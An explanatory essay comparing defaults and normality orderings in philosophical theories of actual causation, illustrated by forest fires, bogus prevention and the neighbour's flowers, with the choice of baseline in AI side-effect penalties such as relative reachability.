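# Default states in actual causation and inaction baselines in AI impact measures

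## Two problems that need a reference point

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about, such as a dropped match and the forest fire it started. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists study it, often to work out who or what is responsible for something. A side-effect penalty, or impact measure, is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent has changed its environment. AI safety researchers work on these penalties to keep agents from doing damage while pursuing a goal. Both subjects need a reference point, something to compare the actual course of events with. Many theories of actual causation use a default, which is the value a variable takes, or the way a system behaves, when nothing unusual happens. Side-effect penalties use a baseline, which is a state they compare with the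 current one.

In an example from the literature on actual causation, a homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her next-door neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. Did the neighbour's inaction kill them? Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, point out that the flowers would have lived if the neighbour had watered them or if the weather had been different, yet some philosophers count only the weather as a cause. In an example from AI safety, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path because that is the quickest way through. How much has the robot changed the room? Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used this example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to introduce the problem of side effects.

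We answer the question about the flowers by imagining a week in which the neighbour watered them, and the question about the room by imagining it with the vase still standing. Neither happened, and in both cases there is more than one alternative we could imagine. Suppose a cat was about to knock the vase over anyway. The robot's impact is the loss of somebody's vase if we compare the room with how the robot found it, but almost nothing if we compare it with how the room would now be if the robot had stayed switched off.

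### The forest fire and the but-for test

Much of the recent work on actual causation starts from a causal model: a list of variables with their possible values, and structural equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. The usual illustration is a forest fire. L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, M is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and FF is 1 if the forest burns. In a dry forest either source of fire suffices, and the equation is

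FF = max(L, M).

In a forest so wet that it takes both, the equation is

FF = min(L, M).

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. The values of L and M determine FF, but a fire that starts in some other way does not force L or M to be 1. Background variables outside the model represent whatever makes the lightning strike or the arsonist act, and they determine L and M.

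The equations let us work out what would happen under an intervention. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a constant and leave every other equation alone. If the arsonist is kept from dropping the match (M = 0), the dry forest burns exactly when lightning strikes, and the wet forest does not burn at all.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that it is not circular to define causation with a model that already contains causal information, because the model's equations describe the results of possible interventions and leave open what actually happened. For example, FF = max(L, M) can be true of a forest that has never burned. They also argue that once the modeller has chosen the variables, which equations are correct is an objective matter that one could in principle check. The choice of variables is partly subjective.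 If the model has no variable for unattended campfires, no definition of cause will count a campfire as a cause of the fire.

The simplest definition is the but-for test, under which an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The idea goes back at least to Hume, and Halpern and Hitchcock describe it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. In a causal model, the test takes a single intervention, which changes the candidate cause and lets the equations determine the other variables. The candidate is a but-for cause if the outcome then no longer occurs.

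| Lightning (L) | Match (M) | Fire if either suffices | Fire if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the lightning strikes and the arsonist also drops the match. In the wet forest, taking away either one prevents the fire, so both pass the test. In the dry forest, either one is enough to burn the forest down, so taking away just one doesn't prevent the fire, and neither passes. By this test, then, neither the lightning nor the match is by itself a cause of the fire in the dry forest, which almost nobody wants to accept.

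### Holding other variables fixed

The most influential repair is the Halpern-Pearl definition, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001 and revised in 2005. It has three conditions. First, the candidate cause and the outcome must both have occurred. Second, and this is the core of the definition, there must be some way of holding other variables fixed under which the outcome depends on the candidate. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping the match did.

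With M fixed at 0, the dry forest burns if lightning strikes and doesn't burn otherwise, so the lightning is a cause. The match is a cause by the same argument, with L fixed at 0. The imagined world that shows the dependence is called the witness. Here it is the bottom row of the table, with no lightning, no match and no fire.

However, freedom to reset other variables can give the wrong verdict in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an outcome that a second, waiting cause would otherwise have produced. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. By the but-for test, Suzy's throw is not a cause, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without it. If we suppose that Billy does not throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw, which is the verdict most people want. But we can just as well suppose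 that Suzy does not throw, and then the shattering depends on Billy's throw, even though his rock never touched the bottle.

The 2005 version blocks the argument that Billy's throw was a cause in two steps. First, the modeller adds variables for whose rock hits the bottle, since a model that records only the throws has the same structure as the dry forest and does not distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Second, the definition requires that, with the candidate cause in place and the other variables fixed as chosen, the outcome still occur even if intermediate events are set back to what they actually were. Billy's throw fails this requirement because his rock did not actually hit, and if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his rock is kept from hitting, the bottle stays whole. Suzy's throw meets the corresponding requirement.

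*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) offers a simpler solution, in which other variables can be held fixed only at their actual values. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock does not hit and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whether or not he throws, and the bottle shatters whichever variables we hold fixed.

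This simplicity has a drawback in the dry forest. Because the arsonist did drop the match, we may no longer suppose that he didn't when testing whether the lightning was a cause. The lightning and the match now form one cause together, and each is only part of it. Halpern thinks this is arguably a merit, since the definition now distinguishes the dry forest from the wet one, where each is a cause in its own right. He also knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

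In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) adopt the modified version, as "one of several proposals", for an algorithm that lists every actual cause of an event in a model. They treat a but-for cause as the special case in which nothing needs to be frozen. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extends the same idea beyond structural equations. It defines an event as an actual cause of an outcome if three requirements hold. First, both occurred. Second, some other condition was true such that, if the event had not occurred while that condition still held, the outcome would not have occurred either. Third, no weaker event meets the first two requirements.

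All these definitions therefore depend on a world that did not occur, and they differ over which such worlds they allow. None of them ranks the allowed worlds by how ordinary or bizarre they are, but theories that add defaults do.

### Penalising an agent for what it changes

If its designer rewards the robot in the room only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but Amodei and colleagues note that the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such harm. They suggest penalising "change to the environment" in general. They expect side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of things may well reflect what people want, and disruption tends to lead away from it. Applying this penalty requires a formula for "change".

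The formula uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each time step t the environment is in some state s, which for the robot includes where it stands, where the box is and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action a, such as a step to the left. The environment then moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a). The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) also assume a special action, the no-op, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The environment can still change during a no-op, for example if the cat gets at the vase.

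With a side-effect penalty, the agent's reward at each step becomes

r(s, a) − β · d(current state; baseline state).

The first term is the ordinary reward for the task. In the second, the baseline state is the one the designer has chosen to compare with the current state. It could be the state at deployment, or the state that would hold now if the agent had never acted or had skipped only its last action. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure that counts the states that are harder to reach from the current state than from the baseline. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of deviation, in units of task reward.

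Two examples from the same paper show what β is for. In one, an agent has to get from A to B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the other, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both kinds of breakage are irreversible, but the designer wants to prevent the first and allow the second. A flat prohibition on irreversible change would rule out the omelette regardless of the reward for making it. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough reward can outweigh it.

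In an example with invented numbers, breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each cause one unit of deviation in total. The short cut through the vase earns 2 in extra task reward, and the omelette earns 50. With β = 0 the agent breaks both. With β = 10 the short cut comes to 2 − 10 = −8, so the agent walks round the vase, but the omelette comes to 50 − 10 = 40, so it still cooks. With β = 60 it breaks neither and makes no omelette. Any β between 2 and 50 gives the behaviour the designer intended.

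However, the formula does not distinguish intended breakage from accidental breakage. The agent breaks the eggs only because the reward for the omelette is large, and it would break the vase too if the reward for speed were equally large. The result also depends heavily on how the designer describes the state. Amodei and colleagues observe that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on the representation and the measure of distance. The modeller of the forest fire has the same kind of freedom in choosing variables.

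Newer work raises the problem for agents built on language models, which send emails and edit databases. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly addressed it when evaluating agents, for instance by replacing real tools with a simulation so that a risky action does no harm. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects in a way that draws explicitly on causal modelling. An action has side effects under this definition if it meets two conditions. First, intervening to make the agent take the action gives different probabilities for the next state of certain external things, such as ledgers or production systems, than a no-op would. Second, the agent cannot freely and instantly undo the change.

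The first half of that definition is very close to the but-for test, except that it specifies the no-op as the alternative to the action. "Without the event" is clear enough when an arsonist either drops a match or does not, but it is much less clear when a robot could have gone left, gone right, waited or put the box down.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a related baseline for a different purpose. Its "baseline value" is how well things go, according to human preferences, if nobody deploys the agent. A robot that accidentally knocks over a vase does worse than this baseline, which the paper calls detrimental, though not catastrophic.

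The two problems resemble each other, but perhaps only superficially. The definitions of actual cause above are used to judge what caused one named outcome, usually after the event. A side-effect penalty is a number that covers the whole state of the environment, and the designer needs it beforehand to shape what the agent will do. Nobody appears to have worked through the comparison in full, so it remains an open question whether causal theorists who pick a default and designers who pick a baseline face the same choice.

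A harder question is whether either field can choose its reference point on principle when the agent's own presence has changed what is normal. Using a default or a baseline requires some answer to what happens when nothing unusual occurs, or when the agent does nothing. If a cleaning robot works in an office for a year, the staff may stop sweeping. A day on which the robot does nothing is then unusual, and it ends with a dirty floor.

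## Why some theories of causation add defaults

The Halpern-Pearl definition uses only the structural equations and the variables' actual values. With well-chosen variables, that is enough to tell Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern and Hitchcock argue that it is not enough in general, because two stories can have the same equations and actual values but seem to have different causes. They call this the problem of isomorphism. Two models are isomorphic if renaming the variables turns one into the other.

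### An antidote without a poison

Philosophers call the standard example bogus prevention. An assassin plans to put a lethal poison in a victim's coffee but changes his mind and leaves it out. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the coffee, which would have neutralised any poison. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people say the antidote did not cause the victim to survive, since there was no poison for it to counteract.

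Let N be 1 if the assassin refrains and 0 if he adds the poison. B is 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS is 1 if the victim survives. Either the assassin's restraint or the antidote is enough to keep the victim alive, so the equation is

VS = max(N, B).

This is the equation for the dry forest, FF = max(L, M), with different letters.

| Assassin refrains, or lightning strikes | Antidote goes in, or match drops | Victim survives, or forest burns |
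|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows what actually happens in both stories. To test whether the antidote is a cause under the 2005 definition, we suppose the assassin does add the poison. The victim then lives with the antidote and dies without it, so the antidote is a cause of survival, with the bottom row as the witness. The extra requirement that ruled out Billy's throw has no effect here, because the model contains no event between the antidote and the survival. Every step matches the argument that the match caused the fire.

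Halpern's modified definition does not distinguish between the two stories either. Because the assassin actually refrained, we can no longer suppose that he added the poison when we test the antidote alone, so the antidote alone is not a cause. But the assassin's restraint and the antidote together are a cause, so the antidote, like the match in the fire story, is now only part of a cause.

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that any definition based only on the equations must give the same answer in both cases. If the answers should differ, the definition must use something else as well. One obvious candidate is the witness, which is an ordinary night in the forest for the fire, with no lightning and no arsonist, and a world in which somebody poisons the victim's coffee and nobody intervenes for the antidote.

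### Ranking the worlds

Their repair adds a normality ordering to the causal model. A world here is an assignment of a value to every variable in the model, such as N = 1, B = 1, VS = 1. It need not satisfy the equations, so in some worlds the match drops in the dry forest and no fire starts.

The modeller first decides which values are typical for each variable. In the forest example, no lightning and no match are typical. Halpern and Hitchcock offer a rough rule for turning these judgements into an ordering of whole worlds. If some variables take more typical values in world s than in world t, and none take less typical values, then s is more normal than t. If some variables take more typical values in s and others take more typical values in t, the two worlds are incomparable, unless there is a special reason to rank them. Incomparable worlds are left unranked, which is different from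 ranking them as equally normal.

The definition of cause then gets one more condition. The witness must be at least as normal as the actual world:

witness ⪰ actual world.

Halpern and Pearl's other conditions are unchanged, and the ordering does not affect what would happen under any intervention. If the assassin poisoned the coffee and the bodyguard did nothing, the victim would still die, but we cannot use that world to show that the antidote was a cause. The condition follows an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller that people who imagine an event away tend to change its exceptional features and leave the routine ones alone.

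In the forest fire, the actual world has lightning and a match, both atypical. The witness has neither, so it is more normal, and the lightning and the match both remain causes. In bogus prevention, suppose that putting poison in coffee is atypical, and so is putting in an antidote. The actual world has an antidote but no poison, while the witness has poison but no antidote. Each world is atypical in a different respect, so the two are incomparable. The witness is therefore not at least as normal as the actual world, and the antidote is not a cause.

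*Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) summarises the condition as disallowing worlds less normal than the actual one, but the paper's formal definition also excludes incomparable worlds. Under the looser wording, the poisoned coffee would be an admissible witness and the antidote would be a cause after all.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), an earlier version of the theory, ranks all worlds on a single scale. No two worlds are incomparable, so the modeller has to say whether a needless antidote is more or less normal than a poisoning with no antidote. The theory gives the right verdict only if the poisoning is ranked as less normal. Halpern and Hitchcock find that ranking unnatural and count being able to avoid it as an advantage of their account. The advantage seems modest, since many people would agree that poisoning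 someone's coffee is less normal than adding an antidote nobody needed.

The bigger difficulty is that the verdict depends on what we consider typical. Some readers objected that poisoning drinks is typical for assassins. If so, both variables have typical values in the witness and atypical values in the actual world, and the antidote becomes a cause of the victim's survival. The authors reply that poisoning is still morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. The account also implies that the assassin's change of heart did not cause the victim to survive, because it has the same witness as the antidote. The authors do not find this especially counterintuitive, but it seems odd to deny that the victim survived because the assassin relented.

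### Better and worse causes

The ordering also allows causation to come in degrees. An event may have several witnesses, and Halpern and Hitchcock grade it by the most normal one, its best witness. They expect people to be more willing to call an event a cause the more normal its best witness is relative to those of other candidate causes.

The homeowner's flowers show how this works. Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D be 1 if they die. The equation is

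D = H × (1 − W).

The weather and the neighbour's inaction both pass the but-for test, but philosophers hold at least four views about the inaction. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that omissions are ever causes. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept them as genuine causes, Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary status, and Sarah McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. These philosophers can all accept the same equation and still disagree about causation. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of disagreement, and they represent each view by a different ranking of the world in which the neighbour waters the flowers.

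| View of omissions | How normal it would be for the neighbour to water | Verdict on her inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Never causes | Less normal than what happened | Not a cause |
| Secondary causes | At least as normal as what happened, but less normal than cool weather | A weaker cause than the weather |
| Genuine causes | About as normal as cool weather | About as good a cause as the weather |
| Depends on norms | Normal if she had promised, for example, but otherwise not | A cause only if she was supposed to water |

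Those who treat omissions as genuine causes face a problem, because their ranking implies that every other neighbour who failed to water the flowers also caused them to die, including neighbours nobody had asked to water them.

Some experimental evidence supports grading. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave people a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Asked on a scale from −3 to 3 whether each of them caused the problem, people gave an average of 2.2 for Professor Smith and −1.2 for the assistant.

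In the obvious model, Professor Smith's taking a pen and the assistant's taking one are both but-for causes, since the problem arises only if both take pens. The best witness for the professor is a world in which only the assistant takes a pen, as she is allowed to. The best witness for the assistant is a world in which only the professor takes one, against the rules, and this world is less normal. When both were allowed to take pens, the ratings fell between the two original ones. People were more inclined to blame the assistant even though her own action had not changed, which fits the idea that people's judgment of one cause depends partly on the other causes.

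Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7 and found a smaller but still significant gap, with ratings of 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When both had permission, the ratings were 3.0 for the professor and 3.53 for the assistant. Explaining these judgments by who broke a rule works only if we can tell who broke it before we know who caused the problem. A rule such as "don't cause problems" would make the explanation circular.

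Grading causes also helps with long chains of events. In *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877, a lit match aboard a ship ignited a cask of rum and the ship burned. Lloyd's took a large insurance loss, and a financially ruined insurance executive killed himself. His widow sued for compensation, and the court ruled that the negligent lighting of the match was not a cause of his death. The match leads to the death only if there is rum nearby, more flammable material, an insurance policy and an unstable executive, and Halpern and Hitchcock treat each of these as atypical. Every witness for the match as a cause of the death must include all four. A witness for Lloyd's loss needs only the executive's instability, so the loss has a more normal witness and is the better cause. The match still counts as a cause to some degree, although the court ruled that it was not one.

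### Hall's short circuits

In *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), Hall had already argued for a distinction between default and deviant behaviour. His argument rests partly on cases he calls short circuits, in which one event both sets up a threat and cancels it. In Hitchcock's version, two bodyguards want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. The first puts an antidote in the victim's drink. The second waits until the antidote is in, then adds poison. He would not have added the poison without the antidote. The victim drinks the mixture and survives.

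With A for the antidote and P for the poison, the equations are

P = A,
VS = max(A, 1 − P).

If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under the 2005 definition. Preemption has the same structure. If we hold fixed that a backup assassin did nothing, the death depends on the first assassin's poison. Most people agree that the first assassin's poison caused the death, but most deny that the antidote caused the survival.

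Hall's remedy gives each variable a default value and treats any other value as a deviation. It then considers what he calls reductions of the situation. A reduction returns some of the deviations to their defaults and adds no new ones, while the equations continue to hold. An event is a cause if the outcome depends on it in the actual situation or in one of its reductions.

In the forest fire case, we can subtract the match, and the fire then depends on the lightning. In bogus prevention, nobody added poison and subtraction can't add it, so the victim's survival never depends on the antidote. In the short circuit, taking away the antidote also takes away the poison, so the victim lives either way. Hall's test thus gives the common verdict in all three cases without ranking whole worlds. It needs only a default for each variable, which someone still has to supply.

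The normality ordering has more trouble with the short circuit. If no antidote and no poison are the typical values, the antidote's value is typical in the witness and atypical in the actual world. The poison is present in both, so the witness is more normal and the antidote is still a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call this reasoning a subtle mistake. They say that because the poison depends on the antidote, we should rank the ways it can depend on the antidote as well as the values. It is most typical for the second bodyguard never to add poison, less typical for him to add it only after the antidote, and least typical for him to add it regardless. In the witness he adds it without the antidote, which is less typical than what he does in the actual world, so the two worlds are incomparable again.

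The second ranking is sensible. But the authors describe the first as reasonable on its face, and the main reason they give against it is its verdict. A theorist who is free to revise a ranking because of its verdict will seldom meet a case that the theory can't handle.

### Whether causation becomes subjective

Halpern and Hitchcock list five things readers may dislike about defaults. Causation would become subjective, because people disagree about what is normal. It would become socially constructed, because the norms include laws and office policies, and value-laden, because they also include moral rules. It would depend on context whenever norms conflict, and it would be vague, because normality comes in degrees.

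They accept all five for actual causation and deny that this is a problem, since the equations remain objective. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013), they call the causal model "the objective core of causation". Actual causation is a more specialised notion, which we use after the event to decide who or what was responsible. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that its purpose is to identify good targets for corrective intervention. If so, it should be selective. A fire investigator who reports that a building burned because of the oxygen in the air is correct, but the report doesn't help anyone prevent another fire.

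The opposing view has a long tradition. John Stuart Mill thought that the real cause of an event was the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that we have no right to single out one of them. Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination". On this view, actual causation is as objective as the equations, and our interests only determine which causes we mention. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that both camps believe in an objective structure and agree that practical interests affect which cause we select. The camps differ over whether the term "actual cause" belongs to the objective structure or to the selection.

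That reply makes the dispute look largely verbal, which may be right, but it does not settle which default to use. The authors hold that people can defend or criticise defaults on rational grounds, as a lawyer would have to in court. They offer a framework for stating defaults but deliberately leave the choice of defaults open.

### Better models in place of defaults

Perhaps the trouble with bogus prevention was never a missing default. The model has no variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. Halpern and Hitchcock point out in a footnote that we can add one. Let PN be 1 if the antidote neutralises poison, which requires both to be in the coffee:

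PN = (1 − N) × B,
VS = max(N, PN).

The victim's survival depends on the antidote only if we again suppose that the assassin added poison. But no neutralisation actually took place, and with poison in the coffee and no neutralisation, the victim dies. The antidote therefore does not count as a cause under the 2005 definition, for the same reason that Billy's throw did not. The authors call this solution arguably preferable to their own.

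It also handles the assassin case better. If we suppose there is no antidote, the victim lives when the assassin refrains and dies when he doesn't, so the assassin's change of heart is a cause of the victim's survival. It was not a cause under the normality ordering.

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer generalise the point in *Cause without Default* (2017), and Fischer sets out their argument in detail in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*. They think that when two isomorphic stories seem to call for different verdicts, we should suspect that at least one of the models is bad. Their rules for a good model forbid values that represent possibilities we are not willing to take seriously. Suppose that some flowers died, and that they would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them. We blame the gardener and not the Queen. Blanchard and Schaffer explain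 this by leaving the Queen out of the model, rather than by saying that it is normal for her not to water flowers.

They also object that standards of normality are many, unclear and sometimes in conflict, so defaults come close to being a "free parameter" that a theorist can set to get the result she wants. And they read experiments like the one with the pens differently. In their view, people who say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not have a norm-free concept of cause, but a bias against rule-breakers interferes with how they apply it. The ratings alone do not settle this, since a biased judgement and a norm-laden concept would produce the same ratings.

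Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, largely accepts the first of these arguments. He works through published counterexamples to the Halpern-Pearl definition and finds that in most of them, adding a well-motivated variable gives the intuitive answer. He also prefers an extra variable to normality in the bodyguard case. But he rejects the conclusion that we can do without normality, because it helps with some other examples and lets us grade causes, and people seem to use it. He proves that extra variables can replace one of the amendments to the original Halpern-Pearl definition, but no one has proved that they can always replace normality.

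Halpern also finds that adding variables to a model can change whether one event counts as a cause of another. For example, if A and B are unconnected events that both occur, A is not a cause of B. But we can add a variable X, which is normally 1, such that B would fail to occur if A and X were both 0. X is in fact 1, so everything we knew about A and B remains true. Yet A now counts as a cause of B, because B depends on A if we suppose that X is 0. A further variable can cancel this result and another can restore it, and Halpern shows that the answer can go back and forth without end.

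Taking normality into account prevents this. Suppose that any world in which a new variable departs from the value its equation gives it is not at least as normal as the actual world. Then X = 0 can't serve as a witness, and Halpern proves that adding variables can't turn a single event that is not a cause into one. He concedes that the assumption is strong, but argues that a feature we had overlooked probably matters only in very abnormal circumstances, or we would have noticed it sooner.

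This weakens the case for replacing defaults with better models but does not refute it. Blanchard and Schaffer can still exclude X = 0 by not treating it as a serious possibility, though doing so looks much like judging what is normal.

### People who disagree but share a model

Fischer makes this point with the example of someone who believes that watering the flowers is the Queen's duty, not the gardener's. Following the advice to represent only serious possibilities, this person draws a model in which the Queen is the only cause. That person's odd view then affects the model as well as the verdict. Fischer thinks that if our sense of what is normal is unclear or biased, it does less harm when it affects only the defaults.

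He does not defend every earlier argument for defaults. He grants that Blanchard and Schaffer are right about isomorphism, and he doubts Halpern and Hitchcock's description of the dispute over the flowers. Moore denies that omissions are causes, but it is implausible that Moore thinks omissions are always more normal than actions, since people breathe more often than not. And someone who thinks the neighbour's inaction could not possibly be a cause might leave it out of her model, in which case the two sides would be using different models.

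Fischer himself discusses how people who disagree ought to proceed, using a dispute over deaths in the central Mediterranean as his example. Frontex, the European border agency, claimed that search-and-rescue missions near the Libyan coast helped explain why more migrants died in 2016 than in 2015. In Fischer's reconstruction, the missions save people directly but also encourage more crossings in worse boats, and the second effect may be larger. Forensic Oceanography, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, disputed the link between the missions and the crossings. It pointed to other causes of the increased danger, such as the supply of seaworthy boats and the involvement of Libyan militias. It also described the private missions as filling a gap European states left when they pulled back from rescue at the end of 2014.

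The two sides disagree about a factual question, whether fewer missions would have meant fewer or safer crossings. They also disagree about whether rescue at sea is the normal state of affairs, so that its withdrawal needs explaining, or an addition to it. If each side draws a model containing only the possibilities it takes seriously, the reader can't tell these disagreements apart. A side may leave out a variable because it thinks the variable makes no difference, or because it thinks nobody should contemplate changing it. Fischer proposes that both sides put every disputed variable into one model, argue about the equations there, and state their norms separately as defaults.

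This seems to be the best argument for defaults in the debate, but it only gives people who disagree a reason to state their defaults openly. It doesn't give either side a reason to adopt the other's defaults.

### Recent definitions

Several recent definitions of actual cause do not use defaults. The definition in *Causality Without Causal Models* does not refer to how normal a world is, and Halpern's modified definition, which Woydt and colleagues adopt, has no normality ordering in its basic form. Sander Beckers does not use one either in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), where the equations may allow more than one outcome. He derives his definition from the role of causal claims in communicating and learning a causal model, and gives little weight to intuitions about examples.

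A definition of actual cause therefore doesn't need a default to be precise or useful for computation. But without one, a modeller who wants the common verdict on the bodyguard has to add a variable for neutralised poison. Otherwise, the modeller has to accept that the antidote has the same causal status as the match. Beckers's approach makes that result easier to accept, because the demand for defaults came largely from intuitions about cases like this one.

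## What can count as the default

A modeller who uses a normality ordering must first decide which value of each variable is typical. Halpern and Hitchcock warn that "default" and "normality" each have several interpretations, all relevant to causation, so any choice is hard to justify. Their later paper on graded causation begins with the logician's sense, in which a default is what we assume when we have no further information. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we assume it flies, and we drop the assumption when we learn it is a penguin.

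Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several ways to choose the default in a causal model. It could be the system's initial state, the course the system would take if nothing disturbed it, the absence of action, what usually happens, what a rule requires, or the way a thing is meant to work. These often agree. Unpoisoned coffee is the default on all of them, which is why the bodyguard's antidote seemed like an easy case. The case of the neighbour and the flowers is harder because they disagree about it.

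### Four orderings for the flowers

The equation for the flowers, with H for hot weather, W for watering and D for death, was

D = H × (1 − W).

Three worlds matter here.

| World | (H, W, D) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Actual world | (1, 0, 1) | Hot weather, no watering, the flowers die |
| Witness for the weather | (0, 0, 0) | Cool weather, no watering, the flowers live |
| Witness for the neighbour's inaction | (1, 1, 0) | Hot weather, the neighbour waters, the flowers live |

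Halpern and Hitchcock assume that it is typical for a variable to take the value its equation gives it, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. D does so in all three worlds, so the ranking depends only on H and W. Below, ≻ means "more normal than", ⪰ means "at least as normal as" and ≡ means "equally normal".

| View of omissions | Ordering |
|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) |
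| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) |
| Genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) |
| Depends on norms (McGrath) | (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) only if the neighbour was supposed to water |

Only Beebee and Moore's ordering always puts the neighbour's witness below the actual world, and so rules it out.

Halpern and Hitchcock also say that Lewis and Schaffer could share Dowe and Hall's ordering but see a smaller difference in normality between the two witnesses. But Halpern and Hitchcock's ordering shows only which of two worlds is more normal, not by how much, so it could distinguish the two views only if the witnesses were tied on one of them.

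Each ordering reproduces somebody's conclusion about the neighbour but doesn't justify that conclusion. A justification would have to come from a general account of what makes a value typical.

### The starting state

Clark Glymour and colleagues suggested in 2010 that judgements of actual causation depend on a system's starting conditions. Halpern and Hitchcock show how to express these conditions as defaults. The modeller picks a start time, each variable's default is its value at that time, and any later change makes its value atypical. This is close to Moore's view that causation relates events, where an event is a change in the state of something. A lightning strike is an event, but the presence of oxygen in the air is not.

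This default is attractive because the state of a system at a given time is a matter of fact, but somebody has to choose the time. Suppose a match starts a fire in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen. Halpern and Hitchcock think we would be willing to call the oxygen a cause of this fire, although we wouldn't for a fire in a kitchen. Livengood suggested to them that we might still consider the match the primary cause, because the match changes while the oxygen is a standing condition. A starting-state default can give either answer, depending on the time chosen. If the starting time is just before someone strikes the match, with the oxygen already in the chamber, only the match departs from its default, but if it is before the oxygen leaked in, both do.

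The result is worse in the flowers example. Suppose the homeowner leaves on a day that is already hot, when nobody is watering, and we take that moment as the starting point. Hot weather and no watering are then both typical, so each witness is less normal than the actual world. Neither the weather nor the neighbour counts as a cause, which leaves the flowers' death without one.

### The undisturbed course

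Systems change even when nobody interferes with them. Hitchcock, Tim Maudlin and Peter Menzies have developed, in different ways, the idea that the default is how a system would behave if nothing disturbed it. A variable's default value at a given time is then the value it would have had at that time without any disturbance.

A default can be the course a system follows when nothing disturbs it. Newtonian mechanics is the classic example, since a body on which no force acts keeps moving at a constant speed in a straight line. Suppose a ball is rolling across a frictionless table. If the default were the ball's starting state, every new position would be a deviation. If the default is its undisturbed course, the ball deviates only when its velocity changes, and only that change needs a cause.

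In mechanics, any net force counts as a disturbance, but we have no comparable theory for gardens. If the garden's undisturbed course includes whatever the weather does, then the flowers' death in a heatwave is part of that course, and watering them would be the disturbance. If the system is only the plants and their soil, the heat is the disturbance, and we get Beebee and Moore's ordering. If somebody normally looks after the garden, regular watering may belong to the undisturbed course, so a week without it would be the disturbance. The verdict depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, and the analogy with physics doesn't help us draw it.

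### The absence of action

Making absence the default for every variable gives Beebee and Moore's ordering more directly, because no lightning, no match and no watering are then all typical. Halpern and Hitchcock describe this as a metaphysical view that positive events and mere absences are fundamentally different. They object that it isn't always clear whether something is an event or an absence, and give the example of an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath.

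Let G be 1 if there is gas, K be 1 if she holds her breath, and S be 1 if she survives. A simple equation for the story is

S = max(1 − G, K).

In the actual world, (G, K, S) is (1, 1, 1). The witness for the hero's holding her breath is (1, 0, 0), in which she breathes the gas and dies. If holding one's breath is an action, K = 0 is typical, so the witness is more normal than the actual world and holding her breath is a cause of her survival. If it is merely not breathing, K = 1 is the absence and therefore typical, so the actual world is more normal than the witness and holding her breath is not a cause. The same facts about the hero and the gas give different verdicts depending on how holding one's breath is classified.

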